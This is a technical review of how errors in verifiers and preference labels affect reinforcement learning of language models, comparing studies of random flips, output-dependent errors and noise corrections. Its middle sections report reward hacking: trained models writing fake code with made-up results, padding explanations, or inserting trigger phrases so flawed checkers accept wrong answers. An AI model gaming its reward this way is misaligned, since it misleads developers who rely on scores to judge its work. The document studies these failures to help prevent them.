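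Suppose that all 16 programs are correct. A whole-group flip gives them all a score of zero, and since the scores are still equal, the model learns nothing. Individual flips reject one or two of them on average, and training then makes those correct programs less probable. As the policy improves, more groups are entirely correct, and more of the updates consist of such noise. (Lv and colleagues had argued that flipping individual answers would only slow convergence and hardly affect the final result. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest a larger cost, at least within a limited training run.)

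Rad and colleagues flipped individual verdicts while training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They sampled eight programs per problem, used no penalty and trained five times in each condition, for 1,410 steps. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training and 20.8% after training with perfect verdicts. With J = 0, its score barely changed, ending at 13.4%, and with J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

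That collapse is faster than we would expect with J so close to zero. A possible reason, according to Rad and colleagues, is that a deteriorating model may write longer outputs, and the software gives a reward of zero to outputs over the length limit. Correct but truncated programs would add false negatives and lower J further.

The table compares the three studies. It uses the best score for Lv and colleagues and for Plesner and colleagues, and the final score for Rad and colleagues.

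| Experiment | Verdicts that flip together | J | Before training | Trained without flips | Trained with flips | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, mathematics | All answers to a problem | 0.2 | About 5% | 75.85% | 72.02% | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues, code | All programs for a problem | 0.8 | 0.487 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 98% |
| Plesner and colleagues, code | None | 0.8 | 0.487 | 0.900 | 0.864 | 91% |
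| Rad and colleagues, code, FPR 20%, FNR 10% | None | 0.7 | 12.8% | 20.8% | 18.6% | 73% |
| Rad and colleagues, code, FNR 70% only | None | 0.3 | 12.8% | 20.8% | 16.0% | 40% |
| Rad and colleagues, code, FPR 70% only | None | 0.3 | 12.8% | 20.8% | 14.6% | 23% |

### Why the results seem to conflict

Lv and colleagues kept 95% of the gain with J = 0.2, while Rad and colleagues kept at most 40% with J = 0.3. This is partly because of when training stopped. Accuracy in Lv and colleagues' runs had levelled off within 150 steps, so a slower run had time to catch up. In Rad and colleagues' runs with positive J, accuracy rose throughout training, so a slower run ended with a lower score. These results are consistent with "rate, not fate" but can't confirm it, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer training would do.

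The effect also depends on the kind of flip and on what the model has to learn. Lv and colleagues flipped the labels on all the answers to a problem together. Plesner and colleagues deducted 0.25 from outputs without a code block and never flipped this deduction. Even with 50% flips, the best score averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training, probably in part because the model still learned to present its code properly.

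A loss can also show up on one measure but not another. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with 40% flips, the model solved 75.6% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% without flips. Given 16 attempts, it solved 89.4% in both cases. The model trained with flips could find as many solutions, but its training had shifted less probability towards them.

At equal J, false positives did more damage than false negatives in Rad and colleagues' experiments. This seems to contradict the late-training result, in which false negatives are what slows learning. But their model started out wrong on about 87% of attempts. For a prompt with that share of wrong outputs, the gap J/σ(p) is 1.55 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. Early in training, then, the equation also favours false negatives. (With groups of only eight programs, the advantage is smaller, because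 an evaluator that rejects most correct programs often rejects the whole group.)

The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B is harder to explain. Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on code with up to 20% whole-group flips, and its best scores stayed close to the 0.658 it reached without noise, although they ran each noisy setting only once. The training method may partly explain the difference. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average, as GRPO does. If a model gets every answer to a problem wrong and all the verdicts flip, PPO can reinforce the wrong answers, while GRPO makes no update. These updates cancel on average, but a model that rarely succeeds gets little correct signal to offset them.

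Two further studies found gaps that "rate, not fate" does not predict. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the penalty alone is enough to lower the endpoint. They also omitted clipping, which limits how far one batch of outputs can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

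*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation makes up for errors by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with varying numbers of answers per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted even with many more answers. This counts against the idea that any kind of extra computation will compensate, but less clearly against the equation. More answers per prompt bring each update closer to its average, but that average is still smaller when J is lower. Adding training steps would test the equation more directly.

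### Gains from random rewards

If the reward is unrelated to correctness, J is zero and the policy should not systematically improve. Yet Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. In a review of the dispute, Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems.

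Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they think amplifies the model's habit of reasoning in code. Clipping can turn random rewards into a non-random update. Plesner and colleagues show that when a reward is as likely to be flipped as not, the average update is zero while output probabilities stay within the clipping limits. Once the probabilities move outside those limits, the update can push them back. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has a negligible effect when training steps are small. Chen and colleagues also consider the effect too weak to explain the gains. They think the model's strength explains them instead, because they see gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

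Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. This is strong evidence that memorisation inflated the scores on MATH-500, but it doesn't explain the gains in other model families. The studies also used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

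## What happens when labelling errors depend on what the model writes?

When an evaluator accepts some kinds of wrong output more readily than others, a mistake that affects 1% of outputs at the start can come to dominate the model's outputs during training. The evaluator's average error rate before training doesn't show whether this will happen, because a rare mistake barely affects the average.

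### How a rare mistake can take over

The argument has three premises:

1. The evaluator accepts some kind of wrong output more often than it accepts correct ones.
2. The policy sometimes produces that kind of output.
3. Training raises the probability of whatever the evaluator accepts, and raises it most for what the evaluator accepts most often.

If all three hold and training moves the policy far enough, these wrong outputs are exploitable false positives, and they displace the correct ones no matter how rare they were at first.

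In an invented example, a policy gives correct answers 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of those answers. Another 59% of the policy's answers are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts 10% of them. The remaining 1% are wrong but persuasive, and the judge accepts 95% of them. The FPR is (59 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.95)/60, or 11.4%, and the FNR is 10%, so J is 0.79. If these errors were random, the judge would easily be good enough to train on.

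If the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, of strength β, measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard choice, the best policy has an exact form, which Rad and colleagues also use:

new share of an output ∝ starting share × exp(s × acceptance rate)

Here s = 1/β, so a larger s means a weaker penalty and a policy that has moved further. Applying the formula to the three types of answer gives this table.

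| s | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Judge accepts | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 59.0% | 1.0% | 42.9% | 11.4% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 75.4% | 22.5% | 2.1% | 72.1% | 17.2% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 88.1% | 56.2% | 0.34 |
| 8.06 | 96.2% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.00 |
| 50 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 95.0% | −0.05 |
| 100 | 21.2% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 93.9% | 95.0% | −0.05 |

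At first, the plainly wrong answers disappear and accuracy climbs. That leaves correct answers and persuasive wrong ones, and the judge accepts the persuasive wrong ones slightly more often. Accuracy peaks at about 96% and then falls to 21%, while the acceptance rate rises throughout. If the judge's errors had been random, with the same 11.4% false positive rate, accuracy would have reached 99.7% at s = 8 and kept rising.

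### Why accuracy peaks when J reaches zero

J is zero exactly where accuracy peaks. When s increases slightly, each output's share changes at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the output's acceptance rate and the average acceptance rate. Let c be the policy's accuracy. Adding up the changes for all correct outputs gives

dc/ds = c × [(1 − FNR) − average acceptance rate]

The average acceptance rate is (1 − FNR)c + FPR(1 − c). Substituting this leaves

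dc/ds = c(1 − c)J

Accuracy therefore rises while J is positive, peaks when J is zero and falls when J is negative. At the peak in the example, 16 of every 17 wrong answers are persuasive. The FPR is then (16 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.10)/17 = 0.9, the same as the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers.

This agrees with Rad and colleagues' rule that the sign of the current J sets the direction of learning. If the errors were random, a developer could measure J once, before training. Here J falls from 0.79 to −0.05 even though the judge never changes. Even a J just below zero will ruin the policy if training continues.

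The same equation is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When selection reweights a population, the average of any fixed trait changes by the covariance between the trait and the reweighting. If the trait is correctness and the reweighting follows acceptance, this covariance is proportional to c(1 − c)J. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the Price equation to language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correctness, and the covariance closely tracked how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model.

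### What follows if a premise fails

Suppose the judge accepts 85% of the persuasive wrong answers instead of 95%. The first premise is then false, and accuracy reaches 99.8% at s = 50 and keeps rising. Persuasive wrong answers still rise at first, from 1% to about 1.9% of outputs, because 85% is well above the initial average of 43%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that such mediocre rewards can also do harm. If a wrong output starts out more probable than the highest-reward output and has a reward above the policy's current average, the policy can stall near that wrong output for a long time.

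The second premise fails if the policy never produces the persuasive answers, because a share of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. Rad and colleagues make the same point about correct solutions that a model cannot find. If the persuasive answers are merely rare, they still take over, but later, unless sampling never produces one. With a starting share of one in a million, accuracy is still above 99.9% at s = 100, but the persuasive answers outnumber the correct ones once s passes 258. Each tenfold cut in the starting share delays that point by another 46 units of s.

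A strong penalty or an early stop limits how far the third premise applies. A developer who stopped at s = 8 would have a policy that is right 96% of the time. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the acceptance rate doesn't show when accuracy has peaked. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a full record of prompts, outputs and verdicts doesn't show this either, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

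### When correct answers and errors are equally acceptable

The first premise is stronger than ordinary gradient training requires. Moya and colleagues study an evaluator that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, so no error has a higher acceptance rate than a correct answer. Under the exponential formula, the ratio between the probabilities of a correct answer and an accepted wrong one would never change. But a language model's outputs share parameters, so an update that makes one output more probable also affects the probabilities of others, and the ratio can change.

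Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. For correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, let u_C, u_E and u_R be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of each group. Moya and colleagues show that q grows if and only if

(u_E − u_C)·(u_C − u_R) + q‖u_E − u_C‖² > 0

The first term, called leakage, is positive if changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour errors over correct outputs. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q as long as the directions stay the same, so errors that are already common tend to spread. In the simplest case, with three possible outputs and a separate parameter for each, the condition reduces to 2q − 1 > 0, so errors gain on correct outputs only if they already make up more than half of what the evaluator accepts.

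In a simulation with shared parameters, accuracy rose throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when q started at 0.5. Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so a copy of the hint would pass the checker. They first trained the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

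### Delay, plateau or collapse

The most detailed experiments on output-dependent errors are in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so they could plant a chosen error in the checker and still measure true accuracy. They trained each model for 500 steps with a close relative of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem.

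The table shows pass@1, the share of new problems that a model solves with a single sampled answer.

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
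| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Egashira and colleagues call an outcome a delay if accuracy lags behind training with a perfect checker but reaches a similar level in the end. OLMo's 80.0% with random false negatives fits that definition only loosely. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off well below that of training with a perfect checker. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, here to almost zero.

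With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly sound working, but with "python" they wrote something resembling a program, followed by a made-up result. The first premise holds for ways of answering, even though a correct answer and an answer containing "python" both receive the full reward. Early in training, working through the sum is accepted only about a fifth of the time, while writing pretend code is accepted every time.

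The models exploited the error less when it was less reliable. When "python" got only 80% of wrong answers accepted, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error at all. A plausible reason is that a model can eventually succeed more than 80% of the time by working honestly, so a shortcut that works only half the time loses its advantage as the model improves.

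### Near misses and false negatives

When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, its false positive rate (FPR) rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every wrong answer was then close enough to be accepted, so most groups of answers received identical rewards and learning stalled. It did not reverse, because a model that learns to get close to the right answer can still get it right. The Qwen model trained this way solved 87.4% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the one trained with a perfect checker and 4.0% for the one trained with the "python" error.

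Egashira and colleagues then halved the zone of accepted near misses, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial FPR was lower, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided zone keeps pushing the model to overestimate or underestimate. A developer who chose the checker with the lower initial FPR would have picked the more harmful one.

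Output-dependent false negatives did much less harm. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer that language-detection software classified as English, so its FNR started close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the software misclassify its answers. For both models, the FNR fell quickly and accuracy then improved, though after a longer delay than in the other experiments.

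The asymmetry follows from the third premise. A false positive rewards the outputs that trigger it, so the policy produces more of them and the false positive rate rises. When a false negative gives some correct answers less reward than others, the policy shifts toward the correct answers that the checker accepts. This shift is possible only if the checker accepts some of the correct answers the policy can produce. If it rejects every correct answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there, however long it trains.

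### Which errors the policy amplifies

To predict whether an error leads to a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t. It measures whether outputs that contain the trigger tend to be better or worse than the other answers to the same problem:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the sampled outputs y that contain t

A*(y) is the adjusted score that output y would receive from a perfect checker. Suppose one of four answers to a problem is correct. The correct answer's adjusted score is +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, C(t) is the average of their scores, (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about 0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, C(t) is −0.58.

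The researchers sampled 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that occurred in 5–15% of them. They then trained 51 models, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase.

| Phrase that the checker accepts | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
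| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. They belong to sound working, so they spread along with it even if they start out rare, and once nearly every output contains the phrase, the checker accepts everything and learning stops. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt without answering. If they were rarer, they tended to die out and do no harm. (Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but the product is highest for "to the result", which finished well below "let me verify".)

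The exponential formula can't explain the two negative cases. The checker always accepts both correct answers and answers with the phrase, so under the formula their ratio would stay fixed. If accuracy starts at 16% and all problems are treated alike, the formula predicts a final accuracy of 56–60% for "reason step by" and 73–77% for "let me verify", depending on how many answers with the phrase are correct. Actual final accuracy was 2% for the first phrase and 89% for the second. Moya and colleagues' condition allows both results, since common errors tend to spread, while rare ones can shrink if learning to solve the problems makes them less likely. Nobody has yet calculated the condition's two terms for these runs, so this explanation is a conjecture.

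### How far the results carry over

Egashira and colleagues used an artificial setting with one arithmetic task and errors they designed themselves. Their main results were similar across three random seeds, with two other training rules and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The phrase experiment used only one model, and 18 of its 51 runs stopped early, mostly because of a time limit. Real evaluators may have several interacting weaknesses. Calculating the conditional advantage also requires gold labels.

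The same error can affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. Accepting near misses led to plateaus in the two main models but made this one collapse at most of the tolerances tested. It could probably produce near misses from the start, so training put little pressure on it to improve.

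Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the link between a trigger and success plays a similar role in open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge and added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy came to exploit the bonus, after between 68 and 478 steps. It did so sooner if the feature had tended to accompany good answers early in training, though six runs are a small sample. On an instruction-following task, the policy began exploiting favoured words at step 116 and self-praise, which mostly accompanied poor answers, at step 478. In the other two settings, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover.

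Egashira and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell in advance what an error will do. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, are more hopeful about predicting this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that decided the outcome. Because they could compute which features mattered, they had a perfect evaluator to compare with imperfect ones. One imperfect evaluator checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features did not lower the score. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The average score from this evaluator ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the perfect evaluator raised the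 true score to 0.87.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each evaluator preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. Together with a short pilot run, these measurements predicted the type of outcome but not its size. Padding lowered the true score by 0.22 points in the original runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and settings. Random errors were not always less harmful. When the evaluator misread each feature 15% of the time, the true score fell to between 0.65 and 0.68 over the same 150 steps, although there was no padding.

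A policy can also learn to exploit labelling errors that nobody planted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge accepted generic openings as solutions, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

Weak software tests had a much smaller effect in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short programming tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests (about three per task) and the other for passing a stricter set (about 105). The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and 48% of the false positives were definitely wrong programs. After 400 steps, though, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of false positives had not grown by then, nor did it grow in a run twice as long.

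Zhang found the same wrong programs among the untrained model's outputs, and the largest group contained 55 different programs with no sign of a shared trick. The tests always accepted those mistakes, but apparently no general way of writing programs passed more often than a genuine attempt to solve the task. The first premise therefore failed. Zhang tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a trick that works across many tasks.

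## Do noise-correction methods work on a model's own outputs?

Correction methods can help when an evaluator makes random errors, but they don't stop a policy from exploiting errors that depend on its output. Most of these methods apply the same error rates to every output, so they change the size of the rewards but not which outputs earn the highest reward.

### A corrected loss for preferences

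The corrected loss for classifiers carries over directly to comparisons between two answers. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every recorded preference has the same probability ε, below 1/2, of being the wrong way round. Their method, robust DPO, replaces the DPO loss with

[(1 − ε) × (loss for the pair as recorded) − ε × (loss for the pair reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

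Let L be the DPO loss for a pair in the correct order, and L′ the loss for the same pair reversed. The record is right with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise L and L′ change places. The average corrected loss is therefore

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL]} / (1 − 2ε)

The L′ terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L/(1 − 2ε). This equals L, the loss that a correct label would give.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on d parameters, apart from a normalising term. With n pairs that cover the feature space well, the average true reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

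√κ/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

κ is large if other policies' outputs can vary in ways that the starting model's outputs barely vary. Robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to match the result from correct labels, or 25 times as many if ε is 40%.

The guarantee requires a known flip rate, ε, that is the same for every pair, and a fixed set of pairs sampled from the starting model. Developers seldom know ε, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic check for suspect labels on five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset, so the rate in one dataset is a poor guide to the rate in another.

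In their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them reversed at random. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold labels. Robust DPO reached an average score of 0.99 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. When they applied the correction to a reward model instead, the trained policy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.94.

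### Other methods for noisy preferences

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose SymPO, a method that doesn't require knowing ε. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one, such as 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the margin by which the policy favours the recorded answer. As with classifiers, random flips then don't change which reward function has the lowest expected loss. With unlimited data that include every possible pair of answers, SymPO learns to rank the answers correctly. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for the policy to improve on the reference model.

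They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and gave robust DPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| SymPO (sigmoid loss) | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

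Robust DPO did no better than DPO here. One possible reason is that the correction adds a constant push of ε/(1 − 2ε) to every pair, including the mislabelled ones. When 40% of the labels are flipped, this constant is 2, while DPO's push is always below 1 and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. The correction is right on average over many possible sets of labels, but training uses only one set. Part of SymPO's lead is unrelated to noise, since it was three points ahead without any flips.

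Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited by assuming instance-independent noise, since people are more likely to mislabel two similar answers than two very different ones. They allow the error rate to depend on whether the first or the second answer is better, and argue that this is equivalent to a single average rate. One of their examples is an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's. If GPT-3's answer is better in 20% of pairs, the average error rate is 20%, which hides that the annotator mislabels every one of those pairs. A policy trained on these labels could learn to imitate GPT-4's style.

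Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, take a more cautious approach. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability q that people prefer the first answer. It then trains on the least favourable probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q)

where ρ sets the degree of caution. With ρ = 0.04 and q = 0.7, a policy that favours the first answer trains as if the probability were 0.61. This discourages confidence when the preference is unclear. But if a judge gives a persuasive wrong answer a 99% chance of being better, the method lowers this only to 97%. With plain yes-or-no labels, q is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to DPO.

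Kim and colleagues treat the prompts and answer pairs as reliable. They argue that noise in these matters even less when developers keep collecting new pairs from the latest policy. New pairs keep the data up to date, but they also give the policy more chances to find answers that the judge overrates.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how much noise preference training tolerates without correction. They analyse a limited number of training steps on N examples that fall into two groups, each with its own preferred response. If the groups are well separated, the model still ranks almost all new pairs correctly until the flip rate ε is within order √(ln N/N) of 1/2. This supports the view that random flips are fairly harmless, but the proof assumes that flips are independent and that new pairs come from the same distribution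 as the training data.

### Corrected rewards

Similar corrections exist for the accept-or-reject rewards of RLVR. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key says 1/3. Their backward correction replaces the reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − FPR)/J

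Suppose the FPR is 10% and the FNR is 20%, so J is 0.7. An accepted output then receives 1.286 and a rejected one −0.143. The errors average out, as with the corrected loss for classifiers, so correct outputs receive 1 on average and wrong ones 0.

Their forward correction needs only the FNR. An accepted output gets a weight of FNR, here 0.2, and a rejected one gets −(1 − FNR), here −0.8. The weights then average zero for correct outputs and −J, here −0.7, for wrong ones. On average, training moves the policy in the same direction as training with a perfect evaluator would, but only 0.7 times as far.

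Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real evaluators, the gains over a rule-based checker were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. This lets the estimate follow changes in the policy if the rechecks are accurate.

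*Noise-corrected GRPO* adapts the backward correction to group-based training. Ordinary GRPO's normalisation cancels the correction completely, so the method divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct verdicts would have given. The paper also gives a version for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division.

With injected random errors, the correction helped in every Dr. GRPO test but often recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40%, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 24.9% to 31.6%, far below the 52.2% the model reached with correct verdicts. Under lighter noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% on school mathematics with the correction, compared with only 65.7% with correct verdicts. Removing the noise can't explain a result better than the noiseless one, so the correction probably also affected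 training in some other way.

The next table shows the Dr. GRPO results with existing reward models, whose errors are natural.

| Reward model and task | FPR | FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B, without → with correction | Llama-3.2-1B, without → with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 72.6% → 74.9% | 64.0% → 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |
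| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 9.0% → 10.5% | 8.6% → 8.7% |

On mathematics, both models learned more from the reward model with the lower J. The opposite should have happened if the errors were random and the measured rates applied during training. The discrepancy may arise because the researchers measured the rates only once, before training, and not on the policy's own mistakes. They took correct answers, changed numbers in half of them to make them wrong, and recorded how often each reward model misjudged the answers.

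### Why a constant correction mostly rescales the update

Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. The forward weights are the original reward minus (1 − FNR), so on average they produce the same update as no correction. The backward correction subtracts a constant and also divides by J, which makes the update larger. In Dr. GRPO, the corrected scores are exactly the uncorrected ones divided by J.

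A larger update can still help by speeding up learning when the number of steps is limited and by offsetting the effect of random errors on the penalty for leaving the reference model. In GRPO, the correction also shifts weight between prompts. With both error rates at 20%, noise shrinks the average update to 60% of its proper size on prompts that the policy solves half the time, and to 41% on those it solves 90% of the time. The correction doesn't make individual verdicts more informative, so errors still make the corrected update vary from batch to batch.

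Misestimating the error rates does limited harm for the same reason. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that wrong estimates only rescale the update, as long as the estimated J is positive.

The correction can't repair errors that depend on the output, because it never changes the order of two outputs' average rewards. The judge in the previous section accepted persuasive wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. After the backward correction, using the judge's error rates at the start of training, persuasive wrong answers still get the highest average reward, at 1.06, compared with 1.00 for correct answers and −0.02 for plainly wrong ones. Dividing by J also acts like a weaker penalty, so accuracy starts to fall sooner, at s = 6.3 instead of 8.06. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either group's corrections on an exploitable false positive.

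### Wrong answers that the model already tends to give

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a correction on errors that match the model's own mistakes. They started from an existing set of problems whose answer keys were supposedly wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of these answers were right, so they used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove them, which eliminated 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

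They then trained the same Qwen model with different shares of wrong keys. Average accuracy fell steadily as the share rose. Compared with training on correct keys, it was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. With every key wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts.

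Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half of the keys wrong and gave it the true noise rates. It did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, and neither did four other modified training methods, none designed specifically for label noise. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys.

The failure makes sense if we calculate J separately for each problem. When the key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so the FNR is 100% and J equals −FPR, which is negative whenever the policy sometimes writes the answer in the key. When the key is right, J is 1. A correction with one pair of rates can't distinguish these two kinds of problem, even if the rates are the true averages, so it keeps rewarding the wrong answer wherever the key is wrong.

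The wrong keys came from the model's own answers, so the model often matched them. Its average training reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The result fits Yang and colleagues' point that a wrong label does harm only if the policy can produce a matching answer.

Random keys did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The model would rarely match such a key, but GRPO gives great weight to rare successes, so a single match in a group of 16 gets an adjusted score of +3.87. Rewarding lucky guesses this strongly could explain the damage, although Zhu and Kang didn't test this.

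The results were similar with natural errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Of 600 sampled training examples, 372 needed correction. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The forward correction again had no consistent benefit and made GPT-OSS-120B significantly worse.

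Zhu and Kang didn't test the backward correction or *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Those methods also use constant rates, so they should fail on wrong keys for the same reason.

### Error rates for each kind of output

Correcting output-dependent errors requires knowing how reliable the evaluator is on each kind of output. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try this for reward models by training a small network to estimate both error rates for each output, then applying the backward correction with those rates. Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate these rates, so the method also uses a small set of correct labels. It adjusts the estimated rates until the corrected labels resemble the correct labels of similar outputs.

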